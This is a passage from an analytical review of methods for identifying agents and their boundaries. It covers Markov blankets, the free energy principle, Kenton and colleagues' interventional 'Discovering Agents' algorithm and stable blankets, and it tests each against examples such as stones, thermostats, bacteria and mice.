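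When there are several objects, each has its own blanket and internal variables, and all of them share one set of external variables.

The algorithm assumes that a system has a blanket and looks for the best place to put it, so it doesn't test whether one exists. It also assumes something weaker than a Markov blanket. The model rules out direct influence between inside and outside, but it lets a single blanket variable respond to both, which can leave the two sides dependent even given the blanket's whole past. The algorithm could therefore return a boundary that isn't a Markov blanket, and the paper doesn't report how much information crosses the boundaries it found.

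### Sorting objects into types

Beck and Ramstead sort objects into types by how their boundaries behave. Two objects are strongly equivalent if their blankets' paths through time have the same statistics, and weakly equivalent if only the long-run frequencies match. For example, a blanket variable that alternates between 0 and 1 has the same long-run frequencies as one set by fair coin tosses, so the two would be weakly but not strongly equivalent.

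A blanket's path depends on the surroundings as well as the object, so these types are specific to an environment, as Beck and Ramstead acknowledge. Two identical thermostats, one in a draughty house and one in a well-insulated one, would have different blanket statistics and count as different types. To check whether they follow the same rule, one can calculate each one's rule from its blanket, as the probability of each action given the sensations that came before.

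### Four simulated systems

Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on four simulations. The table gives the solutions they present as the main results.

| System | Internal | Blanket | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle (five hanging balls) | moving balls | balls in collision | stationary balls |
| Burning fuse | flame | front and back of the flame | burned and unburned fuse |
| Lorenz attractor (one point moving chaotically around two loops) | point on the left loop | point changing loops | point on the right loop |
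| Simulated cell | parts of a nucleus and a membrane | each part's own boundary | the rest |

In Newton's cradle, the moving balls strike the stationary ones, and the same number swing out on the other side. An older method with fixed labels, based on the forces between the balls, always found an object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls internal, whichever side they were on. In this solution, the blanket consists of the colliding balls, so it is empty most of the time. In the second most common solution, the stationary balls were the blanket, the balls swinging on one side were internal, and those swinging on the other were external.

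The fuse tests whether the algorithm can find a flame, which Friston's 2013 account excluded. The algorithm learned from 200 simulated flames, with temperature, fuel and oxidiser recorded at 200 points along the fuse. It followed the flame as it moved, and stopped using the internal label soon after one flame went out. Some runs instead labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these scored lower. Surprisingly, the external variables tracked the flame's position better than the internal ones, while the internal ones tracked heat release.

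The Lorenz attractor has only one element, so it never has an inside and an outside at the same time. The labels divide the point's history into phases, which may be useful for a chaotic system but does not mark a boundary between a thing and its surroundings.

The simulated cell forms from scattered particles that attract and repel one another. Beck and Ramstead allowed up to 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. When the membrane grew whip-like extensions, the algorithm gave it a new label, and so counted one changing membrane as two objects. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching labels.

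None of these systems is an agent in the ordinary sense. The cell comes closest, but it only follows fixed rules of attraction and repulsion, and the simulation doesn't give it anything to sense, seek or avoid.

Beck and Ramstead judged the results mainly by whether the labels matched what a person would see. This is a weak test, because simpler methods might pass it too. Sorting the balls by speed would separate moving balls from stationary ones, and sorting points on the fuse by temperature and fuel would probably identify the flame. A comparison with simple clustering would show what the blanket structure adds, but the paper doesn't include one.

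They also argue that a good label makes future observations less surprising, which would be a stricter test. But they concede that this version of the algorithm can't predict reliably. Its linear model treats anything non-linear as noise, and without new data its labels soon become equally probable.

### Cups

In *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, Possati (2026) adapts the algorithm to product design. He treats the surface of a cup as its blanket and argues that a designer wants the boundary that makes the cup work, which may differ from the one that best fits the data. His version therefore subtracts a penalty from the score for each requirement the cup fails to meet, and the penalty's weight increases while the failure lasts. One such requirement is the temperature of the outside, which should be between 40 and 55 °C for an espresso cup and between 22 and 38 °C for a travel mug.

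He tested this on simulated cups, each with 30 points at different heights. For the same double-walled cup, the espresso requirements gave a blanket of three points and the travel-mug requirements gave one of 21. In another test, he made all 30 points almost identical, so that the data contained practically no information about where a boundary might be. The espresso requirements then gave a blanket of six points in all five runs, and the travel-mug requirements gave three points in all five. (Elsewhere the paper gives the sizes as ten and eight.)

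Possati concludes that when data are uninformative, the requirements determine what kind of object there is. That may suit a designer, who is free to decide what a cup should be, but it is a problem for anyone looking for agents, because an algorithm can return the same boundary every time from data that contain none.

The tests also provide little evidence about blankets. The simulation assigns each point to the group whose average measurements are closest to its own, adjusted by the penalty. This is ordinary clustering with an extra term, and it does not use independence between inside and outside. Possati describes the simulations as illustrating the theory's consistency, not as empirical validation. He also regards the cup as inert, with no active states.

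### Brain scans

In *Parcels and particles*, Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2020) looked for blankets in one person's brain, using scans taken while the person watched moving and stationary dots.

1. They grouped neighbouring measurements into 1,024 small patches and summarised each by a single number at each of 360 moments, 3.22 seconds apart.
2. They estimated how strongly each patch influences the others, using a linear model. They ruled out influences over more than 32 mm, except between matching places in the two hemispheres, and removed connections that didn't improve the model enough to justify their complexity.
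3. They divided the patches into parcels with the procedure from Friston's 2019 monograph, which starts from the most densely connected patch and adds its blanket.
4. They summarised each parcel's blanket by its slowest patterns of activity, treated these patterns as new elements, and started again from the third step.

The 1,024 patches formed 57 parcels, the 57 formed five larger ones, and the five formed one. Friston and colleagues report that the 57 parcels correspond roughly to areas that anatomists distinguish by their cells, and the five to the lobes of the brain.

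It is unclear how much of this comes from the brain rather than the method. Each patch could in principle respond to all 1,024, and 360 scans aren't enough to estimate that many connection strengths without strong assumptions. One of those assumptions, the 32 mm limit, favours compact parcels, much as short-range forces did in the simulated soup. The slower activity at larger scales also follows from the method, which discards fast patterns at every stage, as Friston and colleagues acknowledge. The blankets come from applying the rule of parents, children and co-parents to the estimated connections. A better test would check whether new scans show the independence that those blankets imply.

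Friston and colleagues are fairly modest about the result and offer the analysis as a case study. They had hoped to develop a practical method for simplifying brain data, but the theory, including the question of whether the partition is unique, "proved too involved to support a simple and practical procedure". *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020), however, cites the analysis as striking evidence that brain regions form parcels with blankets. The analysis can't support that claim, because it used a single person's scans and a method that always produces such parcels.

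Hipólito and colleagues also describe blankets in the brain, around single neurons, columns of cortex and whole regions. But they derive these blankets from equations they assume, so their work doesn't show that the blankets can be detected in data. They add that no scale is privileged, so the investigator has to choose between a neuron and a region.

### What the investigator supplies

Each method leaves part of the answer to the data and takes the rest from whoever runs it.

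| Method | Supplied in advance | Left to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Grow-Shrink | target, candidates, threshold for independence | members of the blanket |
| Beck and Ramstead | measurements, maximum number of objects, number of hidden variables, linear dynamics | labels and how they change |
| Possati | measurements, three groups, requirements and tolerances | the group each point joins |
| Friston and colleagues | patches, linear dynamics, distance limit, number of internal states per parcel | strengths of the connections |

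Some of these choices matter less than they might seem to. Beck and Ramstead allowed 11 objects in the simulated cell, and the algorithm left six of them unused. Other choices severely limit the possible results. Beck and Ramstead model the fuse as a line of points, so the boundary of a flame can only be a set of points on that line, regardless of what happens in the surrounding air. In the brain study, no parcel can be smaller than a patch, and at the first stage each parcel has exactly one internal patch because Friston and colleagues set that number "for simplicity".

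Beck and Ramstead's model also can't tell which side of a boundary is the object. When there is only one object, the equations treat internal and external variables alike. If both groups have the same number of hidden variables, swapping their labels gives an equally good fit. In the cradle's second solution, nothing in the physics determines which side's balls are the object and which are its surroundings. Similarly, if the algorithm put the boundary between an animal and its habitat in the right place, somebody would still have to identify which side was the animal.

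## Is everything with a blanket an agent?

Knowing which side of a boundary is the object doesn't tell us whether the object is an agent. Rocks, cups and flames have boundaries too, and a rock's boundary can outlast any animal's. If everything with a blanket were an agent, finding blankets would tell us little about agency.

This objection assumes that a rock's boundary is a Markov blanket, which a simple model confirms. Heat in a stone passes only between neighbouring layers:

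air ↔ outer layer ↔ second layer ↔ core.

The outer layer responds to the air but not the core, and the second layer responds to the core but not the air. Under Friston's 2013 rule, the outer layer is therefore sensory and the second layer active, and none of the forbidden arrows is present. If the disturbances and starting temperatures are independent, the argument about whole histories applies, so someone who knows the temperature histories of both layers learns nothing more about the core from the air's history. The same is true of a cup, with its glaze as the outer layer.

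A blanket is therefore not sufficient for agency. Whether it is necessary depends on how strictly we define a blanket. The strictest definition requires the inside and outside to be independent given the blanket at a single moment. A squirrel that remembers where it buried a nut violates this requirement but is surely an agent, so agents don't need a blanket of that kind. Every division of a system into two parts has a causal blanket, so agents have one only because everything does. The definition over paths is between these two in strictness, and a squirrel can satisfy it at least approximately. It may be a reasonable precondition for agency, but it can't distinguish agents from objects such as stones, which can also satisfy it.

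### Pendulums and riverbanks

Some defenders of the free energy principle have raised the same worry. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) allow that we can think of any system with a blanket as at least a rudimentary agent, but they warn against concluding that it is autonomous. Their counterexample is a pair of pendulum clocks hanging from a movable beam. Each pendulum shakes the beam, which affects the other pendulum, until the two swing in step. We can then infer one pendulum's motion by watching the other. The free energy principle uses the term "active inference" for its account of perception and action as two ways of lowering free energy. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the beam as a blanket and describe the pendulums as engaged in "mere active inference".

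The beam is a poor example of a blanket because both pendulums push it. Watching the beam can make the two pushes dependent, just as watching the detector made the two coins dependent. The stone would have illustrated the problem better.

According to Kirchhoff and colleagues, the pendulums lack a model of what would happen if they acted differently. Organisms have such a model and choose the action with the lowest expected free energy, which the paper calls "adaptive active inference". Its example is a creature that is on a riverbank and can't swim. Suppose the creature expects to be on land with probability 0.999, and a path along the edge carries a 10% chance of falling in. Being on land then has a surprise of about 0.001 bits, and being in the water about 10 bits. The expected surprise is about 1 bit on the edge path and 0.001 bits on a path further inland. A creature that responded only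 to its present surprise would have no reason to prefer either path, because both are on land.

This criterion excludes the stone and an ordinary thermostat, which reacts only to the present temperature. It includes a person, but also a heating controller that simulates tomorrow's temperatures under several schedules and picks the best one. The bacterium is harder to classify. Bacteria such as *E. coli* find food by comparing the concentration of a chemical now with its concentration a few seconds ago, and they change direction more often when the concentration is falling. This requires a short memory but doesn't obviously require comparing possible futures. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* describes this kind of movement as having a short planning horizon. If the horizon can be that short, it isn't clear why a thermostat shouldn't have one too.

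The creature's behaviour may not reveal whether it has a model of the future. In Kirchhoff and colleagues' story, one creature drowns, and natural selection eventually leaves its relatives with a prior belief that creatures like them are not found in water. An inherited reflex to turn back from steep banks would also keep them out of the water. To tell the belief from the reflex, we would have to intervene, for instance by making the water harmless and giving the creature a chance to learn this.

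Kirchhoff and colleagues also argue that the pendulums are confined to the present because they form a Markov chain, whereas organisms depend on events over many timescales. But a person's memories are part of their present state, so a sufficiently detailed description of a person and their surroundings can also form a Markov chain, as in Critch's model of the world. In this account, only the model of the future separates organisms from pendulums, and the blanket contributes nothing to the distinction.

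Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest that adaptive systems ultimately aim to become like the pendulums, in a world so predictable that they no longer have to decide anything. They mention the sea squirt, which digests its own brain after attaching itself to a suitable spot. This has the odd consequence that an animal that succeeded completely would apparently stop being autonomous while still alive.

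### Kinds of particles

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* tries to distinguish agents by which states influence which. It draws three distinctions between particles, each of which consists of internal states and their blanket:

- An *inert* particle has no active states, while an *active* one does. The paper doesn't describe inert particles as inferring anything, because it wants to avoid panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind.
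- A *conservative* particle is one whose own states have negligible random fluctuations, usually because it is large. Other particles are *dissipative*.
- A *strange* particle is one whose active states don't directly influence its internal states. It can detect its own actions only through its senses, so its internal states can be read as encoding probabilities for those actions as well as for the outside world. Other particles are *ordinary*.

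The paper proposes that strange particles may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour, though it calls a thermostat sentient only in a weak sense. The next table applies the test for strangeness to several objects, using only the pattern of influences.

| Object | Active state | Does it directly affect the interior? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | none | – | inert |
| Uranium ore | radiation it emits | no | strange |
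| Thermostat | switch | no | strange |
| Bacterium | rotation of its flagella | yes, protons that drive them enter the cell | ordinary |
| Person, with only the brain as the inside | muscle contractions | no, only through receptors | strange |
| Person, with the rest of the body as the inside | muscle contractions | yes, they use up blood sugar | ordinary |

The stone is inert only if active states have to influence the outside directly, as Sandved-Smith and Da Costa require. Its second layer touches only the outer layer and the core, so that layer doesn't count as an active state. Uranium ore does have an active state, because its radiation depends on its interior, affects its surroundings and is practically unaffected by them. In a large lump, the randomness of individual decays also averages out. The bacterium, by contrast, is small enough for water molecules to jostle it constantly, so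 it fails the condition on fluctuations too.

The criterion based on arrows therefore puts a lump of ore in the same class as a thinking brain and leaves out a bacterium searching for food. It also classifies the same person differently depending on what we count as internal. It probably inherits this problem from the blanket, which it relies on more than the riverbank criterion does.

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa separate two claims that earlier work on the free energy principle had combined. A particle exists if it has a blanket over some period, and planets, cells and people all qualify. A particle is *cognitive* only if, in addition, its most likely internal path given the blanket encodes the correct probabilities for external paths. This is a useful concession that a blanket alone doesn't make something cognitive.

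But the stone seems to pass this test too. If random fluctuations inside it are negligible, we can work back from the core's temperature history to the second layer's, then to the outer layer's, and so to the probabilities for the air. The core therefore encodes "beliefs" about the air in the technical sense, although no part of the stone uses them.

Even a strange particle lacks some of what we would expect of an agent. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* compares it to a fish that appears to hunt for food but, from its own point of view, is carried by a helpful current that brings food to its mouth. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa explain that the particle's internal states encode beliefs about actions and the world but not about themselves, so they can't represent themselves as the cause of the actions. To do that, the particle needs a second group of internal states with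 beliefs about the first. They call such a particle *metacognitive* and propose that a sense of agency consists of a belief about this causal link.

In the version they consider richest, the second group has its own blanket inside the first, and its active states can adjust the first group's beliefs, as attention might. A person would qualify, while the thermostat and presumably the bacterium would not. Nesting alone is not enough, because the centre of a stone also has a blanket within the stone. Requiring a sense of agency is also a demanding test for agency, since the fish in the example is hunting even if it doesn't know that it is.

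### Keeping the boundary

Kirchhoff and colleagues summarise active inference as maintaining one's blanket, which suggests a simpler criterion, that an agent is a system that maintains its own blanket. A stone broken by a hammer doesn't repair itself, but an injured person usually heals. A bacterium repairs its membrane, while a thermostat regulates the room but doesn't maintain its own casing. The criterion therefore counts people and bacteria as agents but excludes stones and thermostats, as most people would expect. Critch's requirement that a system's decisions keep its own decision rule valid has a similar purpose.

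A candle flame is a difficult case because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that keeps it burning. It maintains itself in much the same sense as a bacterium does, so we would need a further reason to deny that it is an agent. The blanket at least has a role here, because it specifies what the system has to maintain. But the distinction between a stone and a bacterium depends on what would happen to the boundary if the activity stopped, and a description of the boundary's present independences doesn't include that.

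Another possible criterion for agency is the amount of information that crosses the boundary marked by the blanket. A lower limit would exclude things as isolated as rocks, and an upper limit would exclude things so open to their surroundings that they are little more than noise.

But a stone's isolation depends on how precisely we measure the stone. If its surface temperature is equally likely to be anywhere within a span of 32 degrees, a reading to the nearest degree provides 5 bits and a reading to the nearest eighth of a degree provides 8. A thermostat's switch provides at most one bit each time it acts, so a minimum could exclude the thermostat and include the stone. The minimum would also exclude a bacterial spore, which can lie dormant for years. A telephone exchange, meanwhile, could handle information at the same rate as a person. Even a suitable range would not settle the question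 of scale, because people exchange information within families and companies that might be agents too.

### Organisational closure

*A Matter of Time* starts from how organisms make themselves and treats Markov blankets as "derived modeling tools". Citing Nave (2025), it argues that the mathematics of free energy may be useful for describing a system but can't identify which systems produce their own boundaries. On this view, an organism must first produce its parts, and a blanket is one way to describe the result.

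The central idea is organisational closure, which a system has if the parts that control its processes are also products of those processes. In a cell, for example, enzymes build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting away. Each would decay without the other. A stone has no such loop. Neither does a thermostat, because a factory made its parts and its user decides which temperature is right. *A Matter of Time* notes that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable state, but that the standards for what counts as stable have different origins.

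Closure by itself would still not be enough for agency. *A Matter of Time* distinguishes four conditions:

- *Autonomy:* the system regenerates the parts that control its processes, while exchanging matter with its surroundings.
- *Goal-directedness:* it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive.
- *Agency:* it anticipates possible futures and adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings accordingly.
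- *Open-endedness:* it can change which futures are possible for it, for instance by developing new ways to sense and act.

The heating controller with a forecast anticipates the future but doesn't regenerate its parts. A bacterium regenerates its parts, so whether it is an agent depends on whether comparing two concentrations counts as anticipation. A person meets all four conditions. The paper presents the conditions as open to exceptions and only partly ordered.

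Kirchhoff and colleagues instead try to express closure as a blanket. They start from the biologist Francisco Varela's question of how an organism can separate itself from surroundings it needs to stay alive. They answer that the blanket states separating the inside from the outside also connect them.

This describes well how separation and exchange can coexist, but they also coexist in the stone's two layers. Kirchhoff and colleagues go further and claim that any system with a blanket embodies processes of self-generation. The pendulums in their own example are a counterexample, because the pendulums neither built the beam nor repair it.

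A closed loop and a blanket can also contain different variables. In the food example with feedback, the loop contains the food but not the wind, while the blanket of the internal state's history contains the wind but not the food, so neither matches the animal. To exclude the food from the loop, we have to ask which parts the animal produces and maintains. Arrows that represent only influence don't distinguish producing something from pushing it.

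Living chemistry may not be the only source of closure. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) considers habits, which can sustain themselves when acting on them creates the conditions for repeating them. It proposes designing artificial agents around such loops, so that a situation would matter to an agent because it helped or threatened a habit. People have described swinging pendulums, pebbles and Watt governors (devices that regulate the speed of steam engines) as minimising free energy, so the paper raises the question of whether minimising free energy could be sufficient for this kind of autonomy. If those descriptions are correct, it can't be, because a pebble has no habits to sustain.

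### What is an organism for?

In *Life, Mind, Agency*, a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, Veit and Browning (2022) argue that blankets leave out evolution. In their view, we can tell which boundaries matter to an organism only by asking how they contribute to its survival and reproduction, so defenders of the free energy principle would have to explain how lowering free energy helps an organism survive and reproduce. Veit and Browning report that Friston and others had described fitness and negative free energy as "the same thing", but see no reason to accept this, because what an organism predicts and what helps it reproduce don't seem to be the same kind of quantity.

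They illustrate the gap with the dark room problem. An animal could apparently avoid surprise by sitting still in a dark room, but animals didn't evolve to do that. Kirchhoff and colleagues' account suggests the reply that animals minimise the surprise they expect in the future, and that natural selection has given them prior beliefs suited to their way of life. An animal that expects to be well fed would therefore find the dark room increasingly surprising as it got hungry.

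This answers the dark room problem, but it means that evolution determines the content of the beliefs. Suppose spawning takes up one week of a salmon's 200-week life and then kills it. If we set probabilities by counting weeks, spawning has a surprise of 7.6 bits, compared with about 0.007 bits for any other week, so a salmon that minimised surprise in this sense would never spawn.

A defender of the free energy principle could assign probabilities to whole lives instead. Spawning is then unsurprising at the end of an adult salmon's life, because most adult salmon end their lives that way. But natural selection explains why they do, since salmon that spawned left descendants. The free energy principle can redescribe the behaviour once we know that it is typical.

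An evolutionary criterion includes the bacterium and the person but excludes the stone. It also excludes the thermostat, whose purpose came from a designer rather than from ancestors that reproduced. But the criterion doesn't always give a single boundary. Worker honeybees rarely have offspring of their own, and their traits spread mainly because their colonies reproduce, so a biologist who asked what selection had shaped could reasonably choose either the bee or the colony as the agent.

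## Can interventions find an agent where correlations cannot?

A trained mouse that always turns right to reach some cheese produces the same data as a clockwork mouse that can only turn right. Since the turn never varies, it is independent of everything else, and its minimal Markov blanket is empty in both cases. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed defining an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, only the trained mouse is an agent, because if someone moves the cheese to the left and leaves it there, the trained mouse will learn to turn left, but the clockwork one will keep turning right.

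### Mechanism variables

Kenton and colleagues use an example with three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. Because of some ice, it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The causal graph is

choice → position → cheese obtained.

They then add a mechanism variable for each of the three, which represents how that variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism of "cheese obtained" is the probability that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

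Intervening on an ordinary variable sets its value on one occasion, for example by placing a fully trained mouse in the left square. Intervening on a mechanism changes how things work on every occasion, so the mouse can find out and adjust. The table shows what the mouse should do under four combinations of mechanisms.

| Mouse ends up where it chose | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
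|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

Changing the ice or the location of the cheese changes the decision rule, so an arrow runs from each of those mechanisms to the mechanism of the choice. These arrows point the opposite way from those between ordinary variables, because the decision rule adapts to the consequences of the choice.

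### Finding the decision

The algorithm takes the list of variables and their mechanisms as given, and works as follows:

1. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, change one and check whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, cut the first mechanism's variable off from its effects. Keep the arrow as a candidate if the second mechanism still responds.
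3. For each candidate, cut the second mechanism's variable off from *its* effects. If the response now stops, call the arrow "terminal".
4. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility (something an agent values for its own sake) if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism.
5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

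In the mouse example, the first step finds the arrows from the ice and the cheese's location to the decision rule. To apply the second step to the ice, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so the arrow from the ice is not terminal. "Cheese obtained" has no effects in the graph, so there is nothing to cut and its arrow remains a candidate.

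In the third step, the experimenter puts the mouse in a random square regardless of its choice. The mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the cheese's location, so this arrow is terminal. The algorithm correctly identifies the mouse's choice as a decision, the cheese as its goal, and its position as only a means to that goal.

The third step excludes things that respond to a change for some other reason. Suppose a marble replaces the mouse, and the experimenter tilts the floor to the left whenever the cheese moves there. The marble's direction changes with the cheese's location, as a decision would. But the marble keeps rolling downhill even when its direction affects nothing else, so the algorithm doesn't label its direction a decision.

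### The theorem and its assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct causal graph, identifies every decision and utility, and assigns each to the right agent, provided that:

- each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each;
- every agent chooses what is best for it in every situation, whatever the mechanisms are;
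- agents break ties between equally good decision rules in a fixed order;
- only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing to them;
- experimenters can make any variable respond to its causes in any deterministic way.

The second assumption is demanding because real mice make mistakes. The fourth rules out false positives by assumption. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithm finds the agents if only agents adapt in this way, but it does not show that only agents do.

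The method could also require a very large number of experiments. A graph of 20 ordinary variables also has 20 mechanism variables, and these 40 variables form 1,560 ordered pairs to test. Each test holds the other 38 variables fixed, and even if each had only two possible values, there would be about 275 billion combinations. Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient procedures, and expect the method to be most useful where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations.

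### Where the causal Markov condition enters

The theorem also relies on the causal Markov condition. Kenton and colleagues model agents and their surroundings as a game whose graph has no loops and whose disturbances are independent. These two properties are enough for the condition to hold.

Finding arrows by intervention hardly depends on it. When the experimenter sets all the other variables, a hidden common cause can't create a false arrow, and a hidden leak like the one from food to the internal state shows up. But interventions can miss an arrow. In the original food example, if the graph leaves out the wind, movement is equally likely whether the experimenter sets the internal state to 0 or 1. The algorithm compares only probabilities, so it would find no arrow, although the internal state does affect movement.

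The condition matters more when Kenton and colleagues use d-separation to work out which mechanisms *should* influence a decision. Suppose the mouse sees a lamp that is more likely to be lit when the cheese is on the right. The lamp's reliability should affect how the mouse reacts to it. D-separation gives this answer because the lamp's mechanism and the cheese's location both affect the lamp, so they become dependent once the lamp is seen. But if the lamp and the cheese's location were correlated only through a cause missing from the graph, d-separation would wrongly imply that the lamp's reliability didn't matter.

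### Things that no longer adapt

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe greatly reduces the flow of water. Kenton and colleagues point out that a test based only on what a system actually does might therefore count the rock as an agent. But if someone widens the pipe, the rock stays the same size, so no arrow runs from the pipe's mechanism to the rock's.

A thermostat responds to the temperature but not to a change in how its switch affects the temperature, so it is not an agent by this definition. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room when switched on. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder.

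The thermostat's designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes. They regard this as an insight into where simple agents get their goals.

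This result is awkward for anyone looking for an agent's edge, because the agent that includes the thermostat also includes engineers who may be far away or dead. The same reasoning applies to evolution. A moth circles a lamp because of a reflex that presumably helped its ancestors before lamps existed. If the moth can't unlearn the reflex but natural selection would eventually change it, the lineage adapts rather than the individual moth. A bacterium probably can't learn to reverse its way of swimming either, so this test may group it with the thermostat, although the criterion of maintaining one's own boundary separated them.

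The result also depends on how long the experimenter waits and whether the system can detect the change. A person who doesn't know that the heater now cools will behave like the thermostat at first. Failure to adapt is therefore weak evidence against agency unless the system has had a fair chance to learn.

### Decisions without bodies

The algorithm identifies which of the given variables are decisions, but not which parts of the world form a body. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, from the later journal version, adds that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The authors illustrate how the choice of variables affects the result with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct.

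| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

All three descriptions are reasonable. In the second, the thermometer counts as a decision because somebody decided to make it that way, not because it decides anything.

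The number of agents the algorithm finds can also depend on how detailed the graph is. In one common design for reinforcement learning, a part called the critic predicts the reward for each action, and a part called the actor uses those predictions to choose an action. The algorithm finds two agents in a detailed graph of this program, because the critic's objective is accurate prediction and the actor's is the highest predicted reward. In a coarser graph, it finds one agent whose objective is reward.

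Conversely, when a person and a robot assistant share a goal, the algorithm wrongly treats them as a single agent. This case violates the theorem's first assumption, and Kenton and colleagues hope to fix the problem. The mistake shows that the algorithm separates agents by their goals, not by the physical gap between them.

Even mechanisms and ordinary variables can be hard to tell apart. A comment on *discovering agents*, a LessWrong page about the paper, points to an example of a program that recommends content using a model of the user. The comment argues that this model is clearly a mechanism for the user's preferences, but Kenton and colleagues include it among the ordinary variables.

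### Stable blankets

A blanket found by observation is correct only for the surroundings where it was observed. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in statistics, where people use a variable's blanket to predict that variable.

Suppose a target equals its cause plus noise, and each of two effects equals the target plus noise. The cause and each noise term have a variance of 1. Someone fits a prediction rule to these data. A change in the surroundings then adds 4 to one of the effects. This simplified version of their example gives the following average squared errors.

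| Variables used to predict the target | Error before the change | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| cause only | 1 | 1 |
| cause and unchanged effect | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| cause and both effects (the Markov blanket) | 0.33 | 2.11 |

The full blanket gives the best predictions before the change and the worst afterwards. Pfister and colleagues call the set in the middle row the "stable blanket". To find it in a causal graph, we delete every child of the target that the changes act on directly, and that child's descendants, then take the target's Markov blanket among the remaining variables. If nothing changes, the stable blanket is the full Markov blanket. If changes can act directly on every variable except the target, the stable blanket contains only the target's direct causes.

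In the food example, holding the animal still removed movement and wind from the internal state's blanket, leaving only smell. Smell is the stable blanket under such changes.

A stable blanket is therefore a poor candidate for an agent's boundary. It tends to include the agent's senses but leave out its actions, because a change in the surroundings is likely to disrupt the actions.

Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, extends the idea to graphs with hidden variables and feedback. Hidden variables can leave several stable sets or none. In one of Xiang's examples, a set of five variables and a quite different set of four both remain reliable. With feedback, Xiang treats all the variables in a loop as one unit. An animal that moves toward food and then smells it forms such a loop with the food, so this approach doesn't separate the animal from the food.

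Pfister and colleagues also assume that the changes never alter how the target responds to its own causes. Agents violate this assumption. If the ice starts sending the mouse the wrong way most of the time, a mouse that used to go right when the lamp was lit will learn to go left. The lamp is still a direct cause of the choice, but it no longer predicts it in the same way. Many machine learning methods rely on the principle that causal mechanisms don't respond to one another, and Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that it fails for an agent's decision rule.

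This failure could be a sign of agency. If a variable's response to its causes changes after an experimenter alters only its effects, the variable may be a decision. The experimenter would still have to rule out accidental interference with the variable itself, as with the marble on the tilted floor.

### Perturbing a boundary that someone has chosen

Several proposals from 2026 start with a division into agent and environment and then test it by intervention. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* describes the boundary, scale and time horizon as parts of the "experimental specification". Its main experiment uses a ring of 210 cells, ten of which are designated as the agent. The experimenters flip one cell, run the simulation with and without the flip, and count how often the difference crosses the boundary in each direction. They also reset the environment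 at every step to its state in the run without the flip, to check whether the agent's cells retain the difference by themselves.

The result changed with the choice of boundary. For one pair of rules, inward influence exceeded outward influence by 44% of their total when the agent was six cells wide, but outward influence was larger by 12% when it was 20 cells wide. Widening the agent moved the boundary and also changed which cells followed which rule, so either change could explain the reversal.

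The paper proves that some information must cross the boundary for an agent to cope with unpredictable challenges. Suppose each challenge is a fair coin toss, the agent has to match it, and information can reach the response only through the agent's sensor, memory and action. If the agent fails with probability ε < 1/2, each step along that path must carry at least 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. At the 79% success rate in one of the paper's simulations, the minimum is about 0.25 bits.

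But reversing every action in that simulation lowers the success rate to 21%, even though the information in each link stays the same. An information measure alone therefore can't show whether a system regulates its surroundings or disrupts them.

In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) separates *agenthood*, which is persisting as a distinct thing, from *agency*, which is making a difference to the outside. He measures agency by channel capacity (also called empowerment), the largest number of bits that a choice of actions can convey to the future state of the outside. The measure counts only actions the system has enough resources to take. In a simulated world where repairs use up resources, removing the system's ability to repair damage left it with no state from which it was guaranteed to stay safe, so it lacked agenthood.

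Channel capacity measures how much a system's actions could affect an outcome, not whether the system adapts. The capacity from the mouse's choice to its position is 0.19 bits whether the ice usually sends the mouse the way it chose or the opposite way, although a mouse that wants the cheese should choose differently in the two cases. A thermostat's switch can also affect the room, so a thermostat can have positive capacity even though it fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

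Tsiokos also shows how a misplaced boundary can create apparent control. In his example, an outside clock determines what happens next. A modeller who mistakes the clock for the agent's action finds 1 bit of control, while the correct model gives zero. He accepts that his results are relative to the chosen variables and time horizons, and doesn't claim that they establish anything about real organisms.

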